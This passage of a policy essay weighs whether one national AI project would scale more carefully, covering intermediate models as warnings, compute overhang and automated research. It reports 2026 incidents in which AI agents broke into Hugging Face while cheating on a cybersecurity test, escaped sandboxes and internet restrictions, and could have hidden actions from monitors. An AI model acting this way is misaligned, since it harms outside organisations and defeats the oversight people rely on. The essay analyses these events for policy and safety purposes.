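Branching would cut the extra compute from 32 per cent to 16. If the main run divides its compute equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, the project can copy the model on day 16 of pre-training and give the copy 16 days of reinforcement learning. The result is a usable model trained with 3.2 times the old frontier's compute. It would be slightly worse than a model designed for that amount of compute, because it has too many parameters for the text it was trained on. Under the earlier assumptions about loss, the difference is equivalent to losing a tenth of its compute.

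Companies have recently given up similar amounts of compute and time for the sake of safety. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitored. If reinforcement learning takes half of a run's compute and all of it is monitored, the monitoring uses 10 per cent as much compute as the run. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, and halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got round its internet restrictions in September. Anthropic delayed pre-training by six weeks, longer than the 32 days for a 3.2-times model, though it said that security incidents had not prompted the delay.

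In August OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out smaller training runs and tests to gather more evidence about how the model would behave. A cautious national project would have to do the same on a larger scale.

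## The warnings that intermediate models provide and who receives them

A national project could add finished intermediate models to a tenfold run with a modest amount of extra compute and a few months' delay. The value of doing so depends on whether the models would give warning (premise 4) and whether somebody would act on it (premise 5).

Warnings reach people in three ways. Test results rise from one model to the next, so testers can see a dangerous skill approaching. Accidents and misuse reveal what models do in real networks, including things nobody thought to test. Users, firms and lawmakers also get to know each generation of models and change their habits, defences and laws, though this is the slowest of the three. Testing requires only that testers have access to the model, but misuse and public adjustment require that people outside the developer can use it.

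### The argument for gradual release

Sam Altman made OpenAI's case for gradual release in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that if increasingly powerful systems arrive in stages, people and institutions have time to understand them, experience their benefits and harms first-hand, adjust the economy and write regulation. Developers can also learn from small mistakes instead of having to get one very powerful system right on the first attempt. Altman added that the balance of benefits and harms from release could shift as systems became more capable, and that OpenAI would then change its release plans.

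The argument for relying on warnings from intermediate models holds only while mistakes do little damage. The most useful intermediate model is strong enough to reveal a problem but too weak to make it irreversible, and nobody knows in advance how wide that range of capability is.

Critics object that releasing models intensifies the race among AI developers. A successful product earns money for the next training run and shows rivals what is possible. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had similar models, so ChatGPT affected its pace more than its technical ability. This objection is much weaker for a single domestic project, which would have no rivals at home. Such a project could in principle release models more gradually than any company, though secrecy and foreign competitors would be the main obstacles.

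Another objection is that people grow used to warnings. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. A false alarm like that makes the next warning easier to dismiss. In 2026 President Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times.

American voters did not seem numb by November, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two subjects, and many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of how voters reacted to the year's accidents.

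### One simulated attack, three results

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step network attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint finished in six of ten. Experts disagree about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the industry's trend, but a defender would want to know about this progression either way.

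Opus 4.6's average already contained some warning. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that the first mistake ends the attempt. The average number of completed steps is then

*p* × (1 − *p*^32) / (1 − *p*)

and the chance of finishing is *p*^32. Working backwards from AISI's results gives these figures.

| Model | AISI's result | Implied success on each step | Implied chance of finishing |
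|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average | 95.3% | 22% |
| Mythos Preview | finished 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 30% |
| Later checkpoint | finished 6 of 10 | 98.4% | 60% |

On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five, but it finished none. If AISI gave it ten attempts too, it had about a 9 per cent chance of failing them all by chance, so the last steps were probably harder than the others. Nobody could have told from Opus 4.6's results alone whether those steps were slightly harder or far beyond the next model, until Mythos Preview's results settled the question.

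Ten attempts is a small sample. If Mythos Preview and the later checkpoint were equally good, the checkpoint would still come out at least this far ahead about 18 per cent of the time. Going from not finishing to finishing is stronger evidence than going from three successes to six.

AISI needed access to the models for these tests, but the models did not have to be public, and one of the three results came from a checkpoint. A secret project could therefore run the same kind of test on its own checkpoints, once they had enough post-training to act as agents. The project would have more trouble reaching the people who read AISI's reports. AISI is an agency of a foreign government and published its findings, which allowed companies and other governments to prepare. A classified American project might share such results with allies, but it would have little reason to tell the owners of ordinary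 networks.

### Accidents and misuse in 2026

The year's best-known accident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into it while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

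At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. The breaches went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Another of the year's cases involved a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training.

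By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI found these cases during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Many would probably have stayed unnoticed without the review.

The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's September escape all began during the developers' own testing or training, before any customer was involved. They are therefore weak evidence that only public release reveals problems, but they do support the narrower claim that contact with the world outside the laboratory reveals them.

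Accidents and attacks have continued since October, and some involved people with no connection to a frontier developer. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) describes an independent researcher whose agent left its test environment and copied customer records from WorkOS, a software company. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis said on 30 October that an outside attacker had used AI agents to get into its internal systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent, while related attacks had succeeded elsewhere.

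Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly carried out several stages of the attack by itself, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026). The agency learned of the breach through a formal report.

Public accounts of such cases tend to be late and incomplete. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the cause in 24 per cent of the cases and named the exact model in 12 per cent. The list does not include incidents that companies did not make public.

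A 70-day delay in reporting an accident matters more in a fast run. If a project used ten times the old frontier's compute over 100 days and had an accident on day 20, it would have used twice the old frontier's compute by then, and nine times the old frontier's compute when the report arrived. At the industry's growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest run grows by only about 36 per cent in 70 days.

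### What people did about the warnings

The response included pauses in training, a letter from employees, an essay by Dario Amodei, the White House accord and the shelving of a model. The companies acted first. During the September pause, OpenAI's engineers had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the weaknesses the agents found and blocked internet access before training resumed on 1 October.

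In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In the accord at the end of the month, companies said they would work to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026).

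These steps set the companies back only slightly. OpenAI's pauses in August and September lasted 25 days in total, about a sixth of the time it takes the industry's largest training runs to double in size. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The companies changed more clearly in what they asked of others, and by the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for legal limits on their own industry.

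The Trump administration drew a different lesson from the same events. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times. He also rejected a pause on more advanced models, and the Force's charter calls for dealing with AI threats without overregulation, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported. A demonstration that AI agents can break into real networks can alarm some readers and encourage others to compete, because it also shows governments how much they might gain by leading. This is a serious problem for premise 5, since a government can respond to a warning by speeding up.

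Congress moved slowly. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents and submit to independent checks. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but they had published a draft on 4 June, so the attack did not inspire it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven related bills cleared a House committee that summer and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes another bill on AI risk, which three Democratic senators introduced before the midterm elections as executives warned about rogue agents and voters grew more anxious.

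The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to quickly assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. None of this had produced a binding federal rule by early December.

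The warnings changed behaviour, but at very different speeds. Developers reacted within weeks, voters and candidates within months, and the law has not yet changed. A 100-day training run that began on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, would have ended on 28 October, six days before the election. Intermediate models can warn lawmakers in time only if the pauses between them are much longer than testing alone would require.

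### The same events under one secret project

If a single classified project had done all frontier training in 2026, with no domestic rivals, outside evaluators or customers, some of the year's events would not have happened and others would have stayed hidden.

| Event | How it arose | How the public learned | Under a secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's test | The victim disclosed it, then OpenAI traced it | Possible if the test network had a way out; the cause could stay secret |
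| Anthropic's breaches | Anthropic's tests | Anthropic disclosed them | As above |
| September escape | OpenAI's training | OpenAI disclosed it | Possible; known only to staff |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's tests | A newspaper report | Known only to staff, unless someone leaked it |
| WorkOS breach | An independent researcher's test | The victim disclosed it, then the researcher came forward | Possible, with an older or openly available model |
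| Attacks on Chainalysis and Perplexity | Attackers using AI agents | The targets disclosed them | As above |

Better security would prevent some of the accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended that a government project physically disconnect its training data centres from outside networks. An agent that escaped its test environment there could not attack another company. This would improve safety, but it would also prevent the kind of event that alerted outsiders. Staff would discover the agent's tendency to escape only by looking for failed attempts, and monitoring is imperfect. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

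The project would also have to connect its model to the outside world eventually, since a government would want to use it for defence or research. The first accident outside the laboratory might then involve a model trained with ten times as much compute as the previous frontier models.

Outsiders would continue to misuse whatever models were still available. Bot Mutiny mentions a report that a group linked to China had used ARTEX, the agent software in the WorkOS case, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Firms would keep learning from such attacks how to defend themselves against older models, but they would learn little about what the project's newest model could do.

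Organisations that suffer a breach will probably still report it, but they may not know who was responsible. Hugging Face described an attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. WorkOS disclosed its breach on 2 November and explained on 6 November, after the researcher came forward, that an AI agent had caused it. If a secret project caused a breach, the explanation would depend on officials who had reasons to withhold it. The Medicare portal case would be the easiest to keep quiet, because the project and the portal would belong to the same government.

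Competition can also bring warnings to light, because one company's accident plausibly prompts rivals to check their own records. Anthropic disclosed its breaches ten days after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. Having several developers lets evaluators compare them, which would be impossible with a single project. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave evaluators access to their best internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

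### Evaluators inside the project

As a substitute, companies are now trying embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. The same reasoning would apply to a classified project, where even less of the evidence could be made public.

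Anthropic gives six METR employees this access. They cannot see user data, legal material or the design of the models, and Anthropic can remove from their reports only information in categories set in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

The arrangement's first major product was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. A single project would have no domestic rivals, but it would have a stronger reason to make the same redactions, to keep those details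 from foreign governments.

Outsiders can also review a company's own account of its risks. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk from models that automate research. It also published an updated review to cover changes it expected in the public version of the report, and explained how the two reviews differed. If a project kept such reviews classified, outsiders could not check how officials had responded to them.

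OpenAI's November agreements give outsiders some protection against interference. Apollo Research may publish two reports on its work at the company, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

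Critics doubt that embedding works even with generous terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compared the six researchers with the large resident teams that examine banks, and predicted that the six would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Money can also compromise independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide.

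A government project could solve the problem of authority with a law that gave evaluators a right of access its managers could not revoke. But the evaluators would probably need security clearances, and whoever granted them could influence who did the evaluating. Publishing an alarming conclusion without permission could also be a crime, whereas at a company it might only break a contract.

### Legislators and whistleblowers

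Legislators are the obvious recipients of warnings that the public cannot see, but they have not always received them. Congress paid for most of the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Senator Harry Truman to stop looking into the project's spending, and officials later briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that staff in a government AI project who found a dangerous capability would alert the project's board, selected officials in the executive branch, and the internal audit and risk-monitoring teams. She did not include Congress or the public, although she proposed that Congress give the board its legal powers. For urgent cases she suggested copying CRITIC, a system that sends the president intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine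 and a half hours to under one hour. A similar system would deliver warnings quickly, but only to people already in the project or the administration.

A law could require the project to report to selected committees after each set of tests. Legislators would then learn of a dangerous result within days, whereas public disclosure typically takes 70 days. But members of Congress have few technical staff to judge the results, and they could not use the results to build public support for a new law. The voters who made AI an election issue in 2026 had read about accidents, data centres and job losses in the news.

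Whistleblowers can fill gaps in official reports if they are willing to take the risk of speaking. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

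Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would partly close that gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, if they reasonably believe what they report. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

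The bill is written for employees of AI companies. Under a government project, many of the same people would become federal employees or contractors, and Hastings-Woodhouse found that their position would be unclear. Contractors are protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the danger. She suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

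She recommended handling disagreements among engineers with a process like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants. A panel of three people, ideally outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each technical objection, and the employee can appeal. A representative could argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous.

These protections cover warnings that stay inside the government, and federal whistleblower law does not protect someone who gives classified information to the press. An employee who thought that the project's managers, the board and the relevant committees were all ignoring a danger would have to choose between staying silent and risking prosecution, a harsher choice than the one Kokotajlo faced.

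## Compute overhang: unused capacity and rapid catch-up

Once one authority controls the chips, a tenfold run is a single decision away, even if nobody plans to make it. Researchers call unused room of this kind a compute overhang. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman defined it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by enlarging their training runs. He suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of training compute:

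overhang = log₁₀(largest run a developer could start now / largest run so far)

A company that uses 30 per cent of its chips for its largest training run could make that run 3.3 times larger by using all of them, so its overhang is about 0.5 orders of magnitude. If pooling multiplies its chips by four to five, the overhang rises to between 1.1 and 1.2, enough for a run 13 to 17 times larger than the last. The overhang rises on the day the government pools the chips, before any new training begins.

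People also use "overhang" to mean that a developer finishes training a model with enough chips to run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more chips than running one copy. One reader of Stein-Perlman's article thought this was what most people meant by the word. He guessed that GPT-4 had taken about 10,000 chips to train and needed about eight to run. Engineers call running a finished model inference, so "inference overhang" is a suitable name for this. A project that closes its compute overhang by training a very large model opens an inference overhang when training ends.

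### The case for using capacity as it arrives

OpenAI's 2023 essay on gradual release also argued for building advanced AI soon. A sentence quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* says that short timelines probably lead to a slower takeoff (the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful systems), partly because of "less of a compute overhang". If the best model already needs nearly all the compute a developer can get, the next one can be larger only by as much as better chips allow. But chips improve every year, so if developers wait ten years, they might be able to build something dangerous on a small cluster, and progress would then be abrupt.

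A participant in that discussion objected that developers in 2023 were spending far less than they could, so a large overhang would remain if AGI were built soon. The objection applies more strongly to a national project, which would begin with more unused capacity than any company has.

Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, has put the trade-off in numbers. If making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because chip production, investment and the supply of trained researchers do not speed up as much, the world loses a year of preparation now and gets half a year back later. Time closer to the danger may be worth more because researchers can then study systems that show the problem, and the world breaks even if it is worth twice as much. Christiano thought faster progress had probably helped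 on balance until around GPT-3 and had probably done harm since.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose used the overhang to argue against a pause. She assumed that a pause would stop large training runs but not chip design, and that computing power per dollar would keep doubling every two and a half years. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, and developers could use the whole gain at once when the pause ended. Ending the pause gradually would help, but compute would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

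On Belrose's figures, pooling produces a gain of four to five times in one day. That is a little over two doublings, the same gain that five to six years of paused training would produce. A real pause would probably build up the overhang faster, because companies might also buy more chips. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists sudden increases in the money available for compute as one thing that could make progress less smooth. Pooling would have much the same effect on the one developer that received the chips.

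The argument is therefore a reason not to pool the chips. Once the government has pooled them, it becomes a reason to use them soon. Progress stays gradual only if the project scales up in small steps instead of going straight to the tenfold run. It could use up its spare capacity through two or three intermediate models in less than a year.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase training compute. Such a limit creates an overhang if chips keep improving while it is in force. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this matters only if developers evade the limit or somebody lifts it suddenly. A limit could end suddenly if it lapsed on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government abandoned it after a scare about a foreign rival. He preferred a limit that rises gradually, or safety audits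 of large runs, to one that ends all at once.

In a national project, the authority that sets the limit might also own the chips, in which case one order could release the entire overhang. If separate companies were under the same limit, lifting it would let each one expand only as far as its own chips allowed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would be fatal to humanity, call the case for hurrying "a pretty bad argument". They give their reasons in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website.

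One argument is that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power to run might soon find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster ones run on the same hardware. Another is that if training takes more chips than inference, the end of training frees chips to run many fast AIs even without those improvements. People who make these arguments also think that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that producing stronger AIs sooner does not solve this.

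Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which suggests he did not take the argument seriously. This is evidence about his motives, but the argument could still be sound. Their point about chips freed after training is the most damaging for a pooled project, because training at full capacity cannot remove both overhangs. Their point about alignment is harder to settle. Belrose holds that researchers learn to control AI mainly by working with successive models, and OpenAI did build new tests from failures that its staff found only by using a model.

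### Catching up or resuming

The effect of a compute overhang depends on how much of the unused compute a developer could turn into capability. Stein-Perlman described two simplified models. In the catch-up model, a developer that stopped enlarging its training runs returns to the underlying curve of progress once it resumes. In the resumption model, progress continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause permanently delays progress by two years. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two but did not know where.

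He also asked how much worse a run of 1e28 FLOP would be if the developer had not done one of 1e27 a year earlier. He was confident that the earlier run would help but unsure how much. A pooled project that skips the intermediate models would be in almost exactly the same position as the developer without the earlier run.

Suppose a developer who skips intermediate sizes benefits from a share *φ* of the increase in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. A run *R* times larger than the last then performs like a well-prepared run *R*^*φ* times larger. The value of *φ* is 1 if the developer catches up fully and 0 if the extra compute is useless without experience.

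| Share of the increase that takes effect | 5 times the compute | 10 times the compute | 500 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 10 | 500 |
| 75% | 3.3 | 5.6 | 106 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 22 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

With 50 per cent catch-up, a tenfold run would bring about five months of progress at Greenblatt's rate, compared with ten for full catch-up. The 500-fold run would still bring more than a year of progress at once, although the catch-up share would probably fall as the skipped range grew.

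The two closest precedents, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, suggest different values of *φ*. If OpenAI achieved the tenfold increase it was aiming for with GPT-4.5, the model's scores imply that *φ* was close to 1, and that inexperience mainly made the project slower and harder rather than the model less capable. Grok 3 did not set a record, which suggests a lower *φ*, though xAI's weaker methods may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI's experience is probably the better guide to a project staffed from several leading companies, but even those staff would never have done a training run ten times larger than the old frontier's.

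A low share also does not remove the danger. The project would learn from its first very large run, and a second run of the same size might then produce a much more capable model on the same chips. A rule that counted only raw training compute would not require new tests, because the FLOP would not have increased.

Stein-Perlman gave other reasons to doubt full catch-up. Each generation of models helps produce the next by speeding up research, earning revenue, attracting investors and researchers, and providing data on how people use it. A developer that skips a generation loses these benefits, so it is unlikely to return to the curve it would have followed.

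He also listed a feedback that slows progress, in which companies or governments become more cautious after a frightening ability appears. A secret project that skipped the intermediate models would lose that feedback too.

There is little historical evidence of rapid catch-up. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts went through several hundred graphs of technical progress for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023), looking for cases in which an outside event interrupted a trend, the inputs kept improving, and the technology then returned quickly to its old path. He found no good example.

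The closest case was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines during that time, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and the record then rose very rapidly for two years but still fell short of the old trend.

Heninger suggested that rapid catch-up is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people move elsewhere while it lasts, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input after losing a major customer. These explanations apply to a pause but not to pooling, since the chips would already exist and the companies' researchers would still be at work. The land speed record is a better precedent for pooling than for a pause, because a much more powerful input became available to the record-breakers in a short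 time. However, it is only one case, and record-breaking cars were a minor pursuit that cost at most tens of millions of dollars.

### Copies after training

An inference overhang appears whenever a large training run ends, whether or not the project has trained at intermediate sizes. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated its size in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. In his toy calculation, the chips that had trained an AGI could perform 40 million forward passes a second. In each pass, the model processes its input once and produces one more fragment of text.

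These assumptions reproduce his figure:

1. A forward pass takes about 1.5 FLOP for each of the model's *p* parameters.
2. Training on a fragment of text takes three times as much, because the procedure must also work out how to adjust the parameters.
3. The model trains on 20 fragments for each parameter, and training costs half as much again to teach it longer tasks.
4. Training therefore takes 3 × 1.5 × 20 × 1.5 × *p*², or 135*p*² FLOP.
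5. A run of 3e27 FLOP gives a model with about 4.7 trillion parameters, which needs 7e12 FLOP for each forward pass.
6. If the run lasts 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, the chips perform 3e20 operations a second. Dividing by 7e12 gives about 42 million forward passes a second.

At ten fragments a second for each copy, that is about 4 million copies at once. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a developer able to train a frontier model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would probably reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, while the compute for a forward pass grows only in proportion to the parameter count. A training run with ten times the compute gives a model about 3.2 times larger,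 so ten times the chips can run about 3.2 times as many copies.

The number of copies also depends on how the project reaches ten times the compute. All figures in the table except the length are relative to the old frontier.

| Run | Chips used | Length | Size of model | Copies the same chips can run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old frontier | 1 | 100 days | 1 | 1 |
| Tenfold, with more chips | 10 | 100 days | 3.2 | 3.2 |
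| Tenfold, with pooling and more time | 4 | 250 days | 3.2 | 1.3 |

A project that relied on pooling and a longer run would end up with a much better model but only slightly more copies of it. It could run more copies on the chips it had not used for training, though a company would need many of those chips for its customers.

Each copy of an AI may do less work than a human researcher. Davidson allowed that an early AGI might need a thousand forward passes to match one second of a human researcher's thought. His 40 million passes a second would then equal about 40,000 people thinking continuously, compared with the hundreds he thought were advancing the best systems at AI companies at the time. Eth and Davidson considered an even larger gap, in which ten million copies at first do only as much as a few thousand experts. They expected this gap to shrink quickly as developers made the models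 cheaper to run.

### Automated research and the next model

Copies that can do AI research may bring the next jump sooner. Davidson guessed that software, meaning every source of progress other than compute, had driven about half of recent progress. He thought software might improve ten times as fast once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. In that case, training algorithms would make ten years of progress in one and become about 10,000 times as efficient.

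Eth and Davidson more cautiously estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months, and that automated research might cut this to a month or two. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at the old pace and three to seven months at the new one. After a tenfold run, a project whose AI could automate research might therefore increase its effective compute another tenfold, without new chips, in about one to two times as long as the first run took.

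Whether the pace would keep rising depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In Eth and Davidson's example, one AI writes a research paper a month, and the first two papers double the number of AIs that the same chips can run.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Time for the first three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | Progress slows down |
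| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Progress speeds up |

In both cases, returns diminish because each doubling needs more papers than the last. Progress still speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because each doubling also doubles the number of AIs. Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Their best guess from past data was between 1 and 4, but they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, so they could not say which case was more likely.

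They lowered the guess because research also needs compute for experiments. Davidson considered this need the strongest objection to very fast progress. Past software improvements came while compute was growing, and some may have depended on that growth. Davidson reported that economists often expect bottlenecks like this one, and that an extreme version of their view would cap progress at two or three times the current pace. Even under that cap, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take seven to ten months.

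Both works describe ways round the compute shortage. Automated researchers could catch design mistakes before an experiment began, stop experiments as soon as the result was clear, and extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They could also work on prompts and the software around a model, which need few large experiments. A reader of Davidson's talk doubted that numbers alone would help as much, since open-source and academic researchers greatly outnumber the staff of the top companies but have made less progress, presumably for lack of compute.

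Pooling only partly eases this limit. The project would have more chips for experiments than any company, but it would also need those chips to run copies of the model and to train the next one. If the tenfold run used every chip for 100 days, the project could do almost no experiments in that time.

The length of training runs is another limit, because some new algorithms give their full benefit only if the project retrains a model from scratch. Davidson replied that a developer with very large software gains could give up a little of them to train faster. If better software had made training 10,000 times as efficient, cutting a three-month run to one month would still leave a gain of about 3,300-fold.

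A pooled project could make the same trade on a smaller scale. With algorithms ten times as efficient, it could match the effective compute of its 100-day run in ten days, or reach 3.2 times that amount in 32 days. A full set of safety tests that took three weeks would last about twice as long as the ten-day run. If the project waited for the results, the interval between models could shrink until it depended more on testing time than on training time.

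These estimates all assume an AI that can do the whole job. Greenblatt estimated that AI currently makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive, far short of Davidson's tenfold.

Davidson proposed that companies watch for two signs that this was changing, and pause if they saw either before they had protective measures in place. The first is that AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth takes less than 18 months. He expected this sign to work if the acceleration was gradual. The second is that a model can complete a wide range of difficult research tasks by itself. He included it in case a new model went from little acceleration to a dangerous amount in one step.

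A project that skipped the intermediate models would be much more likely to need the second sign, because its researchers would have few chances to notice that each generation was speeding them up more than the last. The research tasks would still be a useful test, but the project could learn the result only from the new model, late in its training or afterward.

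## Whether a single project would scale more carefully

A pooled project could train several intermediate models on the way to a tenfold run and still finish within a year, so they would be missing only if its managers chose to skip them. People who favour central control think those managers would have less reason to skip them than any company has today.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a single project would scale more carefully in "The Project", a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-directed effort. The case has four premises: the project would have no domestic rivals to hurry it, it would have a longer lead over China and could use some of that lead for testing, one authority could order a halt,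 and the government could protect the models from theft better than companies can. The fullest reply is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson.

### Rivals and haste

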